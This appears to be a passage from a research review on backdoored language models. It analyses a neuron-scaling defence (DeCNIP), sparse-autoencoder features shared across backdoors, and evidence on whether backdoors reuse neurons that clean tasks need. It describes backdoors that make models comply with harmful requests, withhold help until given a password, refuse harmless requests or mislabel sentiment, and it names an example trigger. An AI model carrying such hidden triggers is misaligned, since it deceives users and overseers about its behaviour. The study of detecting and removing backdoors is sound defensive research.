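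$$\bar a_t - \bar a_n > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\bar a_t - \bar a_n}{\bar a_n} > \lambda$$

or, in some parts of the MLP, if the averages have opposite signs and differ by more than $\eta$. The thresholds vary by model, with $\eta$ between 1 and 1.5 and $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.5. At the lowest thresholds, a neuron whose average rises from 2 to 4 is critical, but one that goes from 10 to 12 is not, because the increase is only 20%. (Li and colleagues apply the test separately to the outputs of the MLP's three weight matrices and call each output a neuron, which is a looser use of the word than the one here.)

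This rule would miss a strictly dormant neuron, because a neuron that averages exactly zero on ordinary requests can't meet either condition. The rule could still select a neuron with a tiny positive average. We therefore can't tell from Li and colleagues' results how active the backdoor neurons were on clean prompts.

DeCNIP multiplies the critical neurons' weights by 0.1 rather than deleting the neurons, and it does this to only about 0.1% of the neurons in each model. Li and colleagues tested it on four attacks, two that fine-tune the model and two that edit its weights directly. The table gives averages over the four attacks, using the attacker's original trigger on 712 harmful requests. The coding score is the share of programming problems that the model solves on its first attempt.

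| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Coding before (%) | Coding after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1 | 0.2 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 30.0 | 0.3 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9 | 1.5 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 0.2 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

Average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. Scores on a 10-point conversation test fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points. On the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

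DeCNIP worked far better against refusal suppression than the pruning in *ToxScreen*, and did much less damage. The models and attacks were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that choosing the right neurons matters a lot. The gap also makes the sentiment result in *ToxScreen* harder to interpret, because nobody has shown that a more precise rule for choosing neurons would fail there.

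Li and colleagues also tried a general method for shrinking language models that is closer to pruning by clean activity. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Average attack success was still 29.9% afterward, and Llama-3.1's coding score dropped from 49.0% to 2.2%. The method ranks weights, not neurons, so it tests the dormant-neuron premise only indirectly, but the results are evidence against clean activity being a good way to find these backdoors.

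DeCNIP may be less practical than it looks. Li and colleagues accepted a substitute trigger if it worked at least 90% as often as the original, but a real defender wouldn't know how often the original works.

### Deleting the same neurons

Li and colleagues also varied how much they weakened the critical neurons. Multiplying the weights by 1 leaves the model unchanged, and multiplying them by 0 deletes the neurons. These are the results for one of the fine-tuned backdoors, in percent:

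| Weights multiplied by | Llama-3.1, attack success | Llama-3.1, coding | Qwen3, attack success | Qwen3, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 48.9 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 48.8 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 79.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 47.9 | 4.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

(The paper's list of settings gives 0.01 as the standard factor, but its text and its coding scores match 0.1.)

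Deleting the neurons stops the backdoor but also destroys the model's ability to write code, so as a group they contribute to both tasks, much like the hybrid filters in image networks. This doesn't count as separability under the definition used here, because removing the neurons also harms clean performance. Yet a milder edit to the same neurons separates the tasks almost perfectly. The backdoor seems to work only when these neurons have a strong effect, while a weak effect is enough for coding.

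Coding survives a 90% cut but collapses after a 99% cut, which is odd because the first cut would do most of the damage if each neuron helped with coding in proportion to its output. Rescaling could explain the pattern. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. Suppose one neuron adds a component of 1,000 to the stream and everything else adds up to a length of 30. If the stream is rescaled to a length of 1, the neuron's component becomes 0.9996. Cutting the original component to 100 lowers the rescaled value only to 0.96, but cutting it to 10 lowers the rescaled value to 0.32. If later layers rely on this large component, the first cut would do little harm, but the second would disrupt the processing of almost any prompt.

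DeCNIP could easily select such neurons, since a neuron with a very large activation can change by more than $\eta$ for reasons unrelated to the trigger. If it did, the loss of coding ability might come from a few neurons that the backdoor never needed, and deleting only the others might remove the backdoor without that loss. Deleting the critical neurons one at a time or in smaller groups would help to settle this, but Li and colleagues didn't report results from such a test.

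### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders to ask a different question: whether different backdoors depend on the same features. They gave identical prompts with triggers to a clean copy of Qwen3-8B and to backdoored copies. For each of about 65,000 features, they measured the average difference in activation:

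$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. The first backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the second kept it from helping until it received a password, and the third made it print a threatening message.

This overlap is very unlikely to be chance if all features are equally likely to change. But features with large activations may change a lot after any fine-tuning, with or without a backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues got better evidence by adding or subtracting each feature's direction and observing the model's behavior, including with backdoors they hadn't used to choose the features. Subtracting one feature reduced by 96% the success of a backdoor that makes the model mislabel a text's sentiment. Subtracting another completely stopped a backdoor that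 makes the model refuse harmless requests, which is the opposite of refusal suppression. Adding a third feature to prompts without a trigger produced the wrong sentiment label 89% of the time.

These results show that backdoors share features with one another, but not that they share features with clean behavior, because a feature can change in response to a backdoor whether or not ordinary tasks need it. Testing for overlap with clean behavior would require subtracting the features on ordinary prompts and measuring any loss of general ability.

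One weak hint of sharing with clean behavior comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who used public autoencoders made for the released models before the backdoors were added. The directions that control the backdoors may therefore be ones that the models already used. But an autoencoder can only reconstruct activations from the directions it has, so it would also represent a completely new backdoor direction as a mix of old ones.

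The other hint comes from blocking the shared features while a model learns a backdoor. This cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95.0% to 3.0%, but it worked less well on backdoors that cause refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues think these backdoors overlap with the model's normal safety and instruction-following mechanisms, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it.

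The sentiment results also suggest that how widely a backdoor spreads may depend as much on how the attacker plants it as on the type of behavior. A single feature could almost switch off the sentiment backdoor when the attacker planted it by fine-tuning, but no single feature reduced its success by more than 42% when the attacker edited weights instead. These results don't directly contradict *ToxScreen*, because labeling a text as positive or negative takes one word, while the backdoor in *ToxScreen* changes the tone of a whole answer.

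Directions that don't come from a backdoor seem to work less well. Harabor and colleagues tried one based on general questions about whether a model is behaving deceptively, and it worked no better than a random direction. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, a similar direction reduced attack success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors. Harabor and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the trigger, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

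### Neurons with one main job

Recent research on neurons in general might lead us to expect backdoors and clean features to use separate neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in image and language models are understandable on their own, contrary to the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

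In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Both findings are about neurons in general and don't measure how a backdoor shares neurons with clean tasks. The two could still share many neurons, because a neuron with a single effect can be used in many contexts. In Shone and Dunlap's example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

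A backdoor could use a neuron in the same way. If an attacker trains a model to write hostile answers, the easiest solution may be to connect the trigger to neurons that already promote hostile words. Each of those neurons would have only one function, but the model would also use them when a user asks for a harsh review. Single-purpose neurons therefore make sharing more likely among the neurons that produce the backdoor's behavior, at least when the model is already capable of it. The neurons that detect the trigger are more likely to be separate, because few ordinary prompts require a model to recognize a phrase like "BadMagic", one of the triggers Li and colleagues used.

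Measurements of how many neurons a model needs at once suggest that it also has room for a separate backdoor. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. In a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen MLPs raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on added loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number needed rose about twentyfold.

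A model can do without most of its neurons on any one token, but the neurons it needs can change with every token. A neuron with low average activity may therefore still matter, like a face-recognition neuron that responds to only one person. *Lazare, veni foras* shows that neurons with little effect on benign tasks can also host a backdoor.

The most direct evidence comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models, including backdoored ones, with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned in pretraining, the model's original training on general text. This is consistent with a backdoor connecting a new trigger to existing neurons, and hard to reconcile with a backdoor made only of neurons that previously did nothing.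 But clean tasks may not need some of the reused neurons, and finding out would require deleting those neurons and retesting the model.
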